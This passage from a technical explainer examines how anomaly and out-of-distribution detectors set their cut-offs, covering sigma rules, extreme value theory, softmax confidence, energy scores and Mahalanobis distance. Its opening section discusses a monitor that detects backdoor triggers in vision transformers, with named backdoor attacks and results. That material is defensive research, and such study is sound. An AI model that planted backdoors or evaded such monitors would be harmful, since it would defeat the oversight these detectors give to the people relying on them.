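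Few papers that use a sigma threshold compare it with an alternative. *DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does, for a monitor that looks for backdoors in image models. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that an attacker trains into a model, so that a particular pattern in an image, the trigger, produces an output the attacker chose.

The models are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and use many "attention heads" to weigh them. On ordinary images, different heads concentrate on different patches. A visible trigger makes nearly all the heads concentrate on the same place, while a faint trigger spread over the whole image makes the attention of some heads far more concentrated than that of others. Huang and colleagues compute one score for each effect. They estimate each score's mean and standard deviation from 128 images presumed to be clean, and flag any image on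 which either score exceeds its mean by three standard deviations. They use the normal curve to estimate that the false-alarm rate is below 0.15%.

They then replaced the three-sigma cut-off with the 99th percentile of the same calibration scores and ran both on four attacks.

| Attack | Detected, three sigma | Detected, 99th percentile | False alarms, three sigma | False alarms, 99th percentile |
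|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | 100% | 100% | 1.58% | 4.29% |
| TrojViT | 90.8% | 89.4% | 5.94% | 5.14% |
| BadCLIP | 100% | 100% | 0.17% | 0.52% |
| BadVision | 96% | 97% | 3.00% | 6.32% |

The sigma rule caught nearly as many backdoored images as the percentile and raised fewer false alarms on three of the four attacks. This is partly because the scores separated backdoored images from clean ones well. On BadCLIP, the average score peaked at 0.998 for backdoored images and 0.878 for clean ones, so the cut-off did not need to be precise. Also, with 128 calibration images, the 99th percentile depends on the two or three highest scores, while a standard deviation uses all 128.

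The comparison doesn't show that the normal curve gave the right rate. Three sigma is normally stricter than the 99th percentile, so it should give fewer false alarms. Since each image has two chances to be flagged, the expected false alarm rates are up to 0.27% for three sigma and about 2% for the percentile. The percentile's worst result was about three times its expected rate, while three sigma's worst, 5.94% on the TrojViT test, was 22 times. That test had 9,500 clean images and 500 backdoored ones, so 5.94% means about 564 false alarms alongside 454 correct ones. A rate of 0.15% would have meant about 14 false alarms. The five older detectors did even worse on that test, flagging 11% to 52% of clean images.

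Huang and colleagues also checked whether the scores of clean images were normally distributed. For three of the attacks, the shares of scores within one, two and three standard deviations were all within 1.6 percentage points of the values for a normal distribution. For TrojViT, 99.09% of scores were within three standard deviations, compared with 99.73% for a normal distribution, and they concluded that the tail was unaffected. That conclusion seems too generous, because 0.91% of the scores lie outside three standard deviations instead of 0.27%, more than three times as many.

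Most of the excess false alarms probably come from the calibration images. Because a defender may not have the data that a downloaded model was built for, Huang and colleagues deliberately calibrated on unrelated pictures, by default nature photographs. The scores of these pictures aren't exchangeable with the scores of the images the model later receives, which affects the percentile as much as the sigma rule. When they calibrated the BadCLIP monitor on 128 photographs of food instead, its false-alarm rate rose from 0.17% to 8.52%. Across all the combinations they tried, the rate ranged from 0.16% to 20.3%, while detection never fell below 88%. The choice of calibration data mattered far more than the choice between a sigma rule and a percentile.

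### Extreme value theory: a curve for the tail alone

Extrapolating beyond the data requires an assumption about how the tail continues. Extreme value theory makes a weaker assumption than the normal curve does, and a limit theorem supports it. *Extreme Binary Classification* (2026) compares this theorem for maxima to the central limit theorem for averages, because the distributions of maxima and averages, after rescaling, each approach a standard family of curves that depends very little on the original distribution.

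The older version of the method uses block maxima. An engineer divides the scores into blocks of equal size, such as one per day, and keeps only the highest score M in each. For large blocks, the distribution of M approaches the generalized extreme value distribution:

P(M ≤ x) ≈ exp{ −[1 + γ(x − b)/a]^(−1/γ) }

Here b sets the location, a sets the scale, and the shape parameter γ describes how heavy the tail is. If a monitor produces 1,000 independent scores a day and the daily maximum exceeds a certain level on one day in a hundred, then a single score exceeds that level about once in 100,000.

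Some monitors already produce block maxima. *EAGLE* (Peng, Huang and Choi, 2026) detects defects in photographs of manufactured parts. It scores each small patch of a photograph by its distance from the nearest stored normal patch, and the photograph's score is its highest patch score. The extreme value curve is fitted to the scores of normal photographs, and the cut-off is the curve's 98% quantile. The theorem cited in the paper assumes that patches are independent, but neighboring patches are not, so the curve's fit should be checked on the data.

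Keeping one score per block discards most of the information about the tail, since the second-highest score on a bad day may exceed the highest on ten quiet ones. The peaks-over-threshold method instead keeps every exceedance of a high threshold u. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, a review of the field, give the central result. For a large majority of well-known distributions, the exceedances of a high enough threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

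P(X > x, given X > u) ≈ [1 + γ(x − u)/β]^(−1/γ)

The scale β sets how far exceedances typically go beyond u. If γ is positive, the tail is a power law with exponent 1/γ. If γ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−(x − u)/β), an exponential tail. If γ is negative, no score can exceed u + β/|γ|. The normal distribution and the much heavier-tailed lognormal both have γ = 0 in the limit, so a fitted γ near zero doesn't show that a score is normal.

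If exceedances of a threshold u follow a generalized Pareto distribution with shape γ and scale β, then exceedances of any higher threshold v also follow one, with the same shape γ and scale β + γ(v − u). This property explains why the family appears here. A family that describes the far tail of many distributions must have it, because raising the threshold within a far tail leaves another far tail that the family must also describe.

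### From a fit to an extreme quantile

Let ζ be the share of all scores that exceed u. Multiplying ζ by the formula above gives the chance that a score exceeds any higher x, and solving for x gives the level that a score exceeds with probability p:

x = u + (β/γ) · [(ζ/p)^γ − 1]

or x = u + β · ln(ζ/p) if γ is zero. Suppose that 1% of scores exceed 3.0 and the fitted scale is 0.5. For a rate of one in a million, ζ/p is 10,000. With γ = 0, the logarithm of 10,000 is 9.21, and the level is 3.0 + 0.5 × 9.21 = 7.6. The table gives the results for other shapes and rates.

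| Target rate | γ = −0.2 | γ = 0 | γ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.9 | 6.5 | 14.6 |
| 1 in a million | 5.1 | 7.6 | 27.7 |

With γ = −0.2, the levels approach an upper limit of 5.5. The shape hardly affects the cut-off for a rate of 1 in 1,000, but for a rate of 1 in 1,000,000 the cut-off ranges from 5.1 to 27.7 depending on the shape. An engineer who assumed γ = 0 and used 7.6 when the true shape was 0.3 would get one false alarm in about 8,300 scores, 120 times the intended rate.

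If the shape parameter γ is right, the method can be far more accurate than the normal curve. For the Student-t distribution with ν = 3, γ is 1/3 and the level exceeded once in a million readings is 59.6 standard deviations. The formula gives 62.6 when it starts from the level that 1% of scores exceed and matches the curve's height there. The normal curve gives 4.75, which these scores exceed about once in 530 readings.

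Hydrologists use the same step to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a shorter record, and researchers have begun to forecast rare language-model failures with related methods.

### Peaks over threshold in anomaly detection

*FourStat* (2026), a paper on anomalies in time series, lists peaks over threshold among the standard ways of setting a cut-off and cites Siffer and colleagues (2017) for it. The user chooses a false-alarm rate, the method fits the generalized Pareto curve to scores above a high quantile, u, and the formula turns the rate into a cut-off. Siffer and colleagues designed their version for streaming data, so it refits the curve whenever a new score exceeds u. It leaves out any score that raised an alarm so that anomalies don't push the cut-off up.

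Asadi (2026), in *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass*, tested whether such cut-offs produce the false-alarm rates they are set for. For each of seven public data sets, Asadi fitted a Gaussian mixture to 60% of the normal records, scored records by how improbable they were under the mixture, and set the cut-off using the peaks-over-threshold method. Asadi then measured the actual false-alarm rate on the remaining normal records.

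| Data set | Features | Achieved, target 1% | Achieved, target 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| KDD-http | 3 | 0.96% | 0.01% |
| KDD-smtp | 3 | 1.06% | 0.07% |
| Mammography | 6 | 1.08% | 0.16% |
| Shuttle | 9 | 1.14% | 0.09% |
| Pendigits | 16 | 1.12% | 0.16% |
| Satellite | 36 | 1.78% | 0.38% |
| Optdigits | 64 | 4.13% | 1.21% |

With up to 16 features, the achieved rate was close to the 1% target, and for the 0.1% target it was at most 1.6 times too high. With 64 features it was 12 times too high. Asadi attributes this to the mixture model, which describes high-dimensional data poorly. The cut-offs also came from the scores of the training records. A model with many parameters fits those records better than new ones, so a tail fitted to their scores ends too early. A separate calibration set would remove that part of the error.

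An accurate false-alarm rate didn't ensure useful detection. On Pendigits, one cut-off achieved a false-alarm rate of 1.12% but caught only 19% of the anomalies, because many anomalies had ordinary scores. These tests also didn't cover false-alarm rates below 1/N, where an empirical quantile provides no estimate and extrapolation would be most useful.

Meivar and Avidan (2026) tested that range for image search in *Web Scale on a Budget*. An image search system receives a photograph of an object and ranks a collection of images by similarity to it. Researchers make the test harder by adding up to 100 million unrelated images, and the result depends on how many of these score higher than the correct match. Processing all of them takes about 556 GPU-hours per model, so Meivar and Avidan tried to predict the result from a random 5% of them.

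If no image in a sample of 5 million ranks above the correct match for a query, counting predicts that none ever will, although several may among the full 100 million. For each such query, Meivar and Avidan fitted a generalized Pareto curve to the similarity scores of the 200 or so most similar images in the sample and used it to estimate the chance that a random image would rank above the match. They reported mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when correct images rank nearer the top. For one model, the true value with 100 million images was 0.266, while the tail fit predicted 0.260 and counting predicted 0.317. Across five models, the tail fit was off by 0.005 on average, and counting was too high by 0.057.

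This is good evidence that extrapolating a tail can work, but the result benefited from averaging. For individual matches in the unobserved part of the tail, the estimated and true probabilities had a correlation of only about 0.4 on a logarithmic scale, but errors in both directions canceled over about 6,000 matches. An engineer who fits one tail to set one alarm has a single noisy estimate, with no others to cancel its error.

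### Objections to fitted tails

The engineer has to choose u because the theory doesn't give its value. If u is too low, the fit includes ordinary scores that don't follow the limiting curve, and if it is too high, few scores remain. *Extreme Binary Classification* notes that a suitable choice exists in theory but is hard to find in practice. The usual response is to repeat the fit at several thresholds, since γ should stay the same if the curve is right. Meivar and Avidan's average error stayed between 0.006 and 0.009 as they moved the threshold from the 90th to the 99th percentile of the scores they kept. *A Statistical-AI Framework for Detecting Transient Flares in SDSS Stripe 82* (2026), a search for sudden brightening in distant galaxies' cores, likewise found a stable shape and cut-off for thresholds from the 90th to the 98th percentile.

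Even a well-fitted cut-off may provide little evidence of anomalies. The same search replaced a fixed sigma rule with a fitted boundary at 3.73σ, set for a 1% false-alarm probability, and flagged 92 of 9,104 objects. One percent of 9,104 is 91, so the boundary would flag about that many even if none of the objects had flared. A separate verification stage therefore has to distinguish real flares from false alarms.

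Having few exceedances is a more serious problem, and no choice of threshold solves it. The standard error of γ is roughly (1 + γ)/√k for k exceedances. In the worked example, 10,000 scores would give 100 exceedances and, if γ is really zero, a standard error of 0.1. Estimates from −0.2 to 0.2 would then be unsurprising, and over that range the one-in-a-million level varies from 5.1 to 16.3, even with the scale held fixed. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 would take 250,000 scores. Meivar and Avidan's method also became unreliable with small samples, its error rising from about 0.005 at 50,000 images to 0.09 at 10,000.

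The practical answer is to extrapolate less far. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) fits the top 2% of scores, requires at least 30 exceedances, and aims for a rate of 1%. With 30 exceedances the standard error of γ is about 0.18, but 1% is so close to 2% that even an error twice that size leaves the cut-off between 0.6 and 0.8 scale units above u. However, the fit also adds little over so short a distance. Thirty exceedances at 2% imply about 1,500 scores, and 15 of those already lie above the 1% level, so an empirical quantile would do nearly as well.

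When scores depend on each other, a sample contains less information than its size suggests. A sensor that overheats for ten minutes may produce 600 high readings from a single event. *DANTE* (2026), which looks for unusual signals in the LIGO gravitational-wave detectors, reuses each data segment in many comparisons between detectors, so its tail fit has 36,941 exceedances but an effective sample size of only about 608. Accounting for this would make the error bar on γ nearly eight times as wide. *DANTE* therefore estimates the uncertainty of its cut-off by resampling whole blocks of data, and still describes the result as model-dependent. Another remedy is to keep only the highest score from each cluster of exceedances, which gives the rate of events instead of the rate of high scores.

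Many machine learning scores have an upper limit, so they cannot have a power-law tail, but an unconstrained fit can still produce one by chance. Meivar and Avidan used similarities that cannot exceed 1, so they required γ to be zero or negative, which changed 10% to 30% of the fits. But a negative γ gives the fitted curve an upper end point, and 20% to 31% of the curves ended below the score of the correct match. For those queries, the fit assigned zero probability to an unrelated image scoring higher, which is too confident for a close match. An engineer can also transform the score before fitting, for instance by converting a confidence p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which have no upper limit. Neither approach helps if many scores are exactly 1, because a smooth curve can't describe many identical values.

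None of these remedies helps if the inputs change. Engelke and colleagues state that their methods treat an extreme new input as a rare draw from the same distribution as the training data. A fit to last year's scores can estimate how often last year's conditions would produce a score of 8, but it contains no information about a new camera or a new kind of user. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) describes a fitted cut-off as "a fitted operating point, not a certified false-alarm guarantee" and calls for tests on held-out data that allow for such shifts. Many thousands of held-out scores can confirm a rate of 1 in 1,000, but they can't confirm the rate of events too rare to appear among them.

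Refitting regularly lets a cut-off follow gradual change. The spacecraft monitor refits its cut-off for each new window of data but limits each change to 5%, because a cut-off that follows the data too readily will adapt to a slowly developing fault and stop flagging it. Even with that limit, the cut-off could double in 15 windows.

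## Why a confident prediction can be wrong on an unfamiliar input

The third premise is that an extreme score identifies the inputs on which a model fails. A classifier's score is usually its confidence, and low values count as extreme. A 99% cut-off works only if confidence falls below 99% on the inputs the classifier gets wrong.

### From logits to a confidence score

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities that add up to 1:

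p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K))

The confidence score is the largest of the model's class probabilities. With two classes, it equals 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is the larger logit minus the smaller one, so it depends only on that difference.

| Gap between the logits | Confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 88.1% |
| 5 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 99.995% |

With two classes, a 99% confidence cut-off corresponds to a gap of 4.6 between the logits. With 1,000 classes, if the other 999 logits are all equal, the top logit must exceed them by 11.5 to reach 99%.

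Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 25 and 20 give the top class the same 99.3% probability as logits of 5 and 0. It also has no option for "none of these", so the cat-and-dog classifier in the first section has to label an airplane as one or the other.

On familiar data, training pushes a network's probabilities toward the true frequencies. The usual training loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct class. Suppose that 70% of the training images with a certain look are cats, and the network gives each of these images a probability q of being a cat. The average loss on them is −0.7 ln(q) − 0.3 ln(1 − q), which is lowest when q matches the true frequency of 0.7. But the loss has no term for inputs unlike any in the training data, so the network's confidence on those inputs depends on how its formula happens to continue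 beyond the data.

### How a ReLU network becomes certain far from its data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, worked out how that formula extends beyond the training data for a common type of network, one built from ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. The proof has four steps.

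1. As long as no unit switches on or off, the whole network is linear, and each logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The switching points divide the space of inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with its own linear formula.
2. Take any input x and multiply it by a growing factor α, which moves it outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so a line that leaves a region can't come back to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line eventually enters one that it never leaves.
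3. In that last region, the logit of class k is α·s_k + a_k, a straight line in α with slope s_k. The logit with the steepest slope outgrows the others, and its lead grows in proportion to α.
4. Softmax turns the growing lead into a confidence that approaches 1.

If the slopes of a two-class network's scores differ by 0.5 per unit of distance and their constants are equal, the network is 99.3% confident at a distance of 10 and 99.995% confident at 20. The result holds for almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical weights in the last region. Hein and colleagues consider identical weights hardly imaginable in a normally trained network.

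Some classifiers become less confident on inputs unlike their training data. Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks, whose logits shrink with distance from the training examples, approach equal probabilities for all classes far from those examples. With ten classes, such a network's confidence there is about 10%.

The theorem was tested by multiplying the pixel values of random noise images until an ordinary ReLU classifier reached 99.9% confidence. Every image reached that confidence at some factor, and the median factor ranged from 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits to 28.1 for one trained on house numbers.

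### Bounded inputs and normalization layers

The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded. Most of the scaled noise images had pixel values outside the valid range. Even after Hein and colleagues forced these images back into that range, ordinary networks gave at least 98.7% of them a confidence above 95%.

A deployed classifier is more likely to receive an ordinary photograph of something outside its classes than scaled noise. The table shows results for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes and frogs. The miss rate is the share of unfamiliar images that go unflagged when the cut-off is set to flag 5% of familiar ones. The last two columns are for a network that was also trained to give all ten classes equal probability on noise images altered to produce high confidence.

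| Images shown | Mean confidence, ordinary | Missed, ordinary | Mean confidence, noise-trained | Missed, noise-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 94.9% | – | 94.8% | – |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 78.3% | 26.3% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-100 (other objects) | 76.4% | 71.5% | 76.4% | 71.1% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 66.7% | 74.5% | 67.7% |
| Smoothed noise | 82.5% | 81.8% | 10.0% | 0% |

The ordinary network was on average 80% confident about which of its ten classes a house number belonged to. The house-number images are well inside the valid range, so the far-field theorem doesn't explain this result. Noise training removed the overconfidence on noise and most of it on house numbers without reducing accuracy, but it didn't help with photographs that resemble the training images.

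Normalization layers limit the theorem too. Transformers, which include most current language models, usually contain layer normalization or a close variant, which rescales the activity in a layer to a standard size for each input. If every value in an input grows by the same large factor, the rescaling cancels the factor, and the logits level off. (Batch normalization, common in older image networks, applies a fixed scaling once training is over, so the four steps still go through.)

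In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) studied infinitely wide networks that predict a number. They proved that without layer normalization, some training sets lead to predictions that grow without limit, but that with one such layer anywhere in the network, the average prediction over random starting weights stays bounded for every training set. Small real networks behaved the same way on three toy problems. The guarantee depends on training as well as architecture, because they also showed that no single bound covers every set of weights that fits the training data equally well.

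However, bounded logits can still produce high confidence. With two classes, a logit gap that levels off at 10 gives 99.995% confidence. So for most current models, the theorem no longer implies that confidence must approach 1 far from the data, but layer normalization doesn't make it fall there either.

### Calibration is an average over the reference distribution

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of its predictions at 80% confidence are right. The standard measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. This gap can be small on familiar data. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces an image dataset for testing out-of-distribution detectors, reports calibration errors of 1.3% and 4.8% for two classifiers with accuracies of about 96% and 94% on the same task.

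Calibration compares confidence with accuracy over groups of inputs drawn from the reference distribution, so a model can be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated on a subset. Suppose a model is 99% confident on every input and is right on 99% of familiar ones. Then a new kind of input comes to make up 1% of the total. The model is still 99% confident on the new inputs but gets half of them wrong.

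| Inputs | Share | Confidence | Error rate | Errors per million inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 99% | 99% | 1% | 9,900 |
| New | 1% | 99% | 50% | 5,000 |
| All | 100% | 99% | 1.49% | 14,900 |

The overall error rate rises only from 1% to about 1.5%, although the error rate for the new group is 50 times what the confidence implies. The new group makes up 1% of inputs but now accounts for a third of all errors. The overall calibration error is about half a percentage point, smaller than that of the better classifier in *ICONIC-444*.

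In a check of 1,000 recent predictions, an engineer would find 15 errors on average, instead of the 10 expected at 99% confidence. But chance alone produces 15 or more errors about one time in 12 when nothing has changed. Recalibrating on the new mixture of inputs would lower every confidence score to 98.5%, which is slightly too low for the familiar inputs and far too high for the new ones. To correct the confidence for the new inputs, the engineer needs a way to identify them other than the confidence score, which is 99% for both groups.

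The overall error rate also depends on the share of inputs that are new, which nobody controls. If that share grows to 10%, the error rate is 5.9%, even though the model and its confidence have not changed.

### How well confidence and energy separate unfamiliar images

In 2017 Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed the largest softmax probability as a baseline for detecting errors and out-of-distribution inputs. *VOLTA* (2026) still describes it as the simplest and most widely used baseline, and the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls it useful but not "a sufficient safety mechanism".

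The best-known alternative is the energy score, which uses the same logits:

E = −ln(e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K))

Lower energy is supposed to mean a more familiar input. As *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant-disease classifiers, notes, energy keeps the absolute size of the logits, which softmax discards. Logits of 5 and 0 have an energy of about −5, and logits of 25 and 20 about −25, but both pairs give 99.3% confidence. The two scores are closely related, since the logarithm of the confidence equals the largest logit plus the energy.

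Energy helps detect unfamiliar inputs when they produce small logits. It can still fail far from the training data, because if a ReLU network's largest logit keeps growing, the energy keeps falling and the input looks increasingly familiar.

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, compared the two scores on 11 public classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and on six types of network trained on CIFAR-100. The table gives the AUROC and the miss rate for each score. The AUROC is the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a more suspicious score than a random familiar one; guessing would give 50%. The miss rate is the share of unfamiliar images that raise no alarm when 5% of familiar images do.

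| Unfamiliar images | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, energy | Missed, confidence | Missed, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, similar | 77.2% | 71.8% | 73.2% | 73.4% |
| ImageNet, less similar | 85.2% | 78.5% | 53.6% | 56.7% |
| CIFAR-100, similar | 78.1% | 78.5% | 78.9% | 78.2% |
| CIFAR-100, less similar | 75.0% | 77.0% | 83.6% | 81.9% |

Both scores are somewhat informative, but they miss more than half of the unfamiliar images in every row. On CIFAR-100, both missed a larger share of the images that were less similar to the training data, including handwritten digits, textures and landscapes, than of the more similar ones. So confidence is a poor measure of how far an input lies from the training data.

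The averages also hide large differences between models. Lee and Kang tested two differently trained versions of ResNet-50, a standard image network. Energy had an AUROC of 83.6% on one and 52.5% on the other, where it missed 96% of unfamiliar images, slightly more than the 95% that would be missed by flagging 5% of all images at random. Confidence varied less, with AUROCs of 81.1% and 77.5%.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) examined the effect of training more systematically, using 56 versions of ResNet-50 and 21 detectors. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) reported in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* that no detector was best for all of them, and that some training methods that raised accuracy made detection slightly worse. An engineer who updates a model therefore has to retest its detector, even if the new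 model is more accurate.

The hardest recent test is *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, for which Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that carry one of the 1,000 labels but show something else, such as a Denison barb (an aquarium fish) labeled as an electric ray. They ran 21 detectors on eight classifiers. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the confidence-based detector missed between 70.5% and 85.8% of the images, depending on the classifier, and the energy-based detector missed between 67.2% and 88.9%. The best of the 168 detector-classifier pairs, which used a form of Mahalanobis distance, missed 64.4%.

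These images had already misled the people who built ImageNet, so they are close to a worst case. On easier sets, the classifier that did best overall, paired with the best detector for each set, missed only 1.2% of plant photographs and 16.9% of a carefully checked set of other objects.

Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested models that match images to written labels, adding names of things outside the 1,000 known classes so that an image could match one of those instead. For one model, SigLIP2-g, the best score without extra names missed 71.8% of the images. Adding about 19,600 names of close relatives of the known classes, generated by a language model, reduced this to 51.3%. Adding the correct names reduced it to 6.0%. The model's internal description of the images was good enough to separate nearly all of them, but a designer can't list the right names before knowing which inputs will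 appear.

Developers can also fit a detector to examples of unfamiliar images, but testing it on images from the same dataset can overstate how well it works. Lee and Kang fitted a linear rule to the internal features of the ImageNet classifiers. The rule missed 5.0% of unfamiliar images when they fitted it on one half of a dataset and tested it on the other, but 35.3% when they tested it on a dataset not used for fitting. For CIFAR-100, the miss rate rose from 26.2% to 79.8%. The rule had mostly learned to recognize particular datasets rather than unfamiliar images in general.

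### Token probabilities and stated confidence in language models

A language model chooses each token (a word or part of one) using probabilities from softmax. Perplexity summarizes the probabilities of the tokens in a whole text and is high when they were improbable. If the third premise held, a model's own output would have a higher perplexity when its input was unfamiliar.

Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AP-OOD* using PEGASUS, a model trained to summarize BBC news articles. They gave it other kinds of text and measured how well two scores separated the resulting summaries from those of BBC articles. One of the scores, entropy, measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens.

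| Input text | AUROC, perplexity | AUROC, entropy |
|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 41.7% | 59.8% |
| Articles from many newspapers | 52.9% | 76.9% |
| Reddit posts | 82.6% | 93.4% |
| Chat conversations | 77.9% | 87.1% |

Perplexity did worse than guessing at identifying CNN and Daily Mail articles as unfamiliar, because the model tended to give its summaries of them higher probabilities than its summaries of familiar articles. One likely reason is a failure that Hofmann and colleagues describe from earlier work, in which such models, given a CNN article, often output "All images are copyrighted" instead of a summary. Each word of a stock phrase is easy to predict, so the phrase gets a high probability even when it is useless as a summary.

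The model's internal representations identified unfamiliar texts much better than its token probabilities did. A detector that Hofmann and colleagues trained on the representations of the input text had an average AUROC of 98.9% and missed 4.7% of unfamiliar texts, while perplexity missed 63.2%. PEGASUS is small and narrowly trained by current standards, so these rates may not hold for general chat models. The mechanism still applies more generally, because a token's probability measures how well it fits the preceding text, and a false or useless sentence can fit very well.

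A chat model can also state its confidence in words, for instance "I am 90% sure". That number is part of the generated text and may not match the token probabilities. Stated confidence therefore needs its own calibration test, and the result is again an average over the test questions. If a model says "90% sure" and is right nine times in ten on general knowledge, it could still be right only half the time when it says the same about a company's internal documents.

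### Where confidence works well

The third premise holds up much better on familiar data. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores on convolutional networks and vision transformers, using four training datasets. Simple scores based on the softmax probabilities, including the largest probability, were among the best at detecting errors on ordinary test images for both types of network. Energy and the largest raw logit did best for the convolutional networks on unfamiliar images similar to the training data, while scores based on the geometry of the internal features did best on less similar images. They also cite a medical-imaging comparison in which no score beat the largest probability across all sources of failure.

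Ranking inputs by confidence can catch most of a model's errors. Suppose that all inputs are familiar, and that a calibrated model is 99.9% confident on 80% of them and 90% confident on the rest. Its overall error rate is 2.08%, and passing the less confident fifth to a person removes 96% of the errors. A perfect OOD detector would remove none, because it would flag none of the inputs. Most OOD benchmarks count an alarm on a misclassified familiar image as a false alarm, which makes confidence look less useful than it is.

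Temperature scaling is a simple correction for overconfidence that divides every logit by a constant T, chosen on held-out data so that confidence matches accuracy. With T = 2, a gap of 5 between two logits becomes 2.5 and the confidence falls from 99.3% to 92.4%, while the predicted class stays the same. With two classes, scaling also leaves the ranking of inputs by confidence unchanged, so the miss rate at a given false-alarm rate can't improve. With more classes, the ranking can change. *RankOOD* (2025) reports that, averaged over three benchmarks, temperature-scaled confidence had a slightly higher AUROC than energy (84.2% against 83.7%) and a lower miss rate (53.4% against 59.1%). Scaling helps little far from the training data, because a ReLU network with T = 2 still reaches the same confidence at about twice the distance.

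An ensemble averages the probabilities of several separately trained networks, which lowers confidence wherever they disagree. This can help even on inputs far from the training data. If five ReLU networks each approach certainty on such an input, but three predict one class and two predict another, the ensemble's confidence approaches 60%. The benefit disappears when all five predict the same wrong class, which is more likely if they share training data and architecture.

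An object detector that overlooks a pedestrian draws no box around the person, so there is no confidence score to check. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained a second network to predict from an image whether a detector would miss someone. On ordinary photographs, the detector found 64.3% of the people overall and 84.5% of those in the images that the second network accepted. On drawings, paintings, tattoos and bad-weather scenes, the detector found on average 34.2% of the people in accepted images. When a nearest-neighbor distance score was used to accept images instead, the figure was 32.8% on these unfamiliar images, although it had been 19 points lower than the second network's on ordinary photographs.

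## Distance and likelihood scores, and the Gaussian assumption inside them

A classifier's confidence compares the known classes with each other, so it can be high on an input that resembles none of them. The third premise might hold better for a score that measures unfamiliarity directly, such as the input's distance from the training data or the probability density that a model of that data gives it. Many scores of both kinds rely on a normal distribution in many dimensions.

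### Mahalanobis distance: a z-score in many dimensions

Suppose that two features of an image each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on familiar data, and a correlation of 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance, and each feature is two standard deviations out. But the first point fits the usual pattern and the second breaks it. The Mahalanobis distance D takes the correlation into account:

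D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of features, μ is the list of their means, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how each pair varies together. With a single feature, D is the size of the ordinary z-score. In the example, the formula becomes

D² = (x₁² − 1.6·x₁x₂ + x₂²) / 0.36

and gives a distance of 2.1 for (2, 2) and 6.3 for (2, −2).

In 2018 Kimin Lee and colleagues adapted this distance to classifiers. Their method uses the features a network computes just before its logits. It calculates a mean for each class and one covariance matrix for all classes, based on each training input's deviation from its own class mean. A new input's score is its distance to the nearest class mean. If the example had a second class with its mean at (3, −1), the point (2, −2) would be only 1.05 from that mean and would be scored as similar to the training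 data.

The method treats each class as a many-dimensional normal distribution, and it assumes that all classes have the same covariance.

### Why three sigmas means little in high dimensions

With many features, a distance of 3 is not rare even if the data are perfectly normal.

| Features | Share of points beyond a distance of 3 | Middle 99% of distances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.01 to 2.8 |
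| 2 | 1.1% | 0.1 to 3.3 |
| 10 | 53% | 1.5 to 5.0 |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 8.2 to 11.8 |
| 3,072 | over 99.99% | 53.6 to 57.2 |

Once the correlations are removed, D² is the sum of one squared z-score per feature. Each averages 1, so with d features D² averages d, and D is usually close to √d. The standard deviation of D stays near 0.7 as d grows.

The probability density is still highest at the mean, but very little volume lies near it. The volume of a thin shell at distance r grows as r^(d−1), while the density falls as exp(−r²/2), and their product peaks at r = √(d−1). A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. In that many dimensions, the density at the mean is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times the density at a typical point, yet almost no samples fall near the mean.

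An engineer can allow for the number of features when setting the cut-off. With 1,024 normally distributed features, a false-alarm rate of 0.135% requires a cut-off of about 34.1, which is only 2.1 above the typical distance of 32. But an input can be unusual because it is too close to the mean, and a cut-off that flags only large distances will miss it.

### Mahalanobis++: what heavy-tailed features do to the distance

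In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) investigated why the Mahalanobis distance works well on some image classifiers and badly on others. They used NINCO, a set of unfamiliar photographs whose creators had removed any showing one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A Swin model with 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet missed 58.2% of these photographs when the cut-off flagged 5% of familiar ones. A less accurate vision transformer, at 84.5%, missed only 31.3%.

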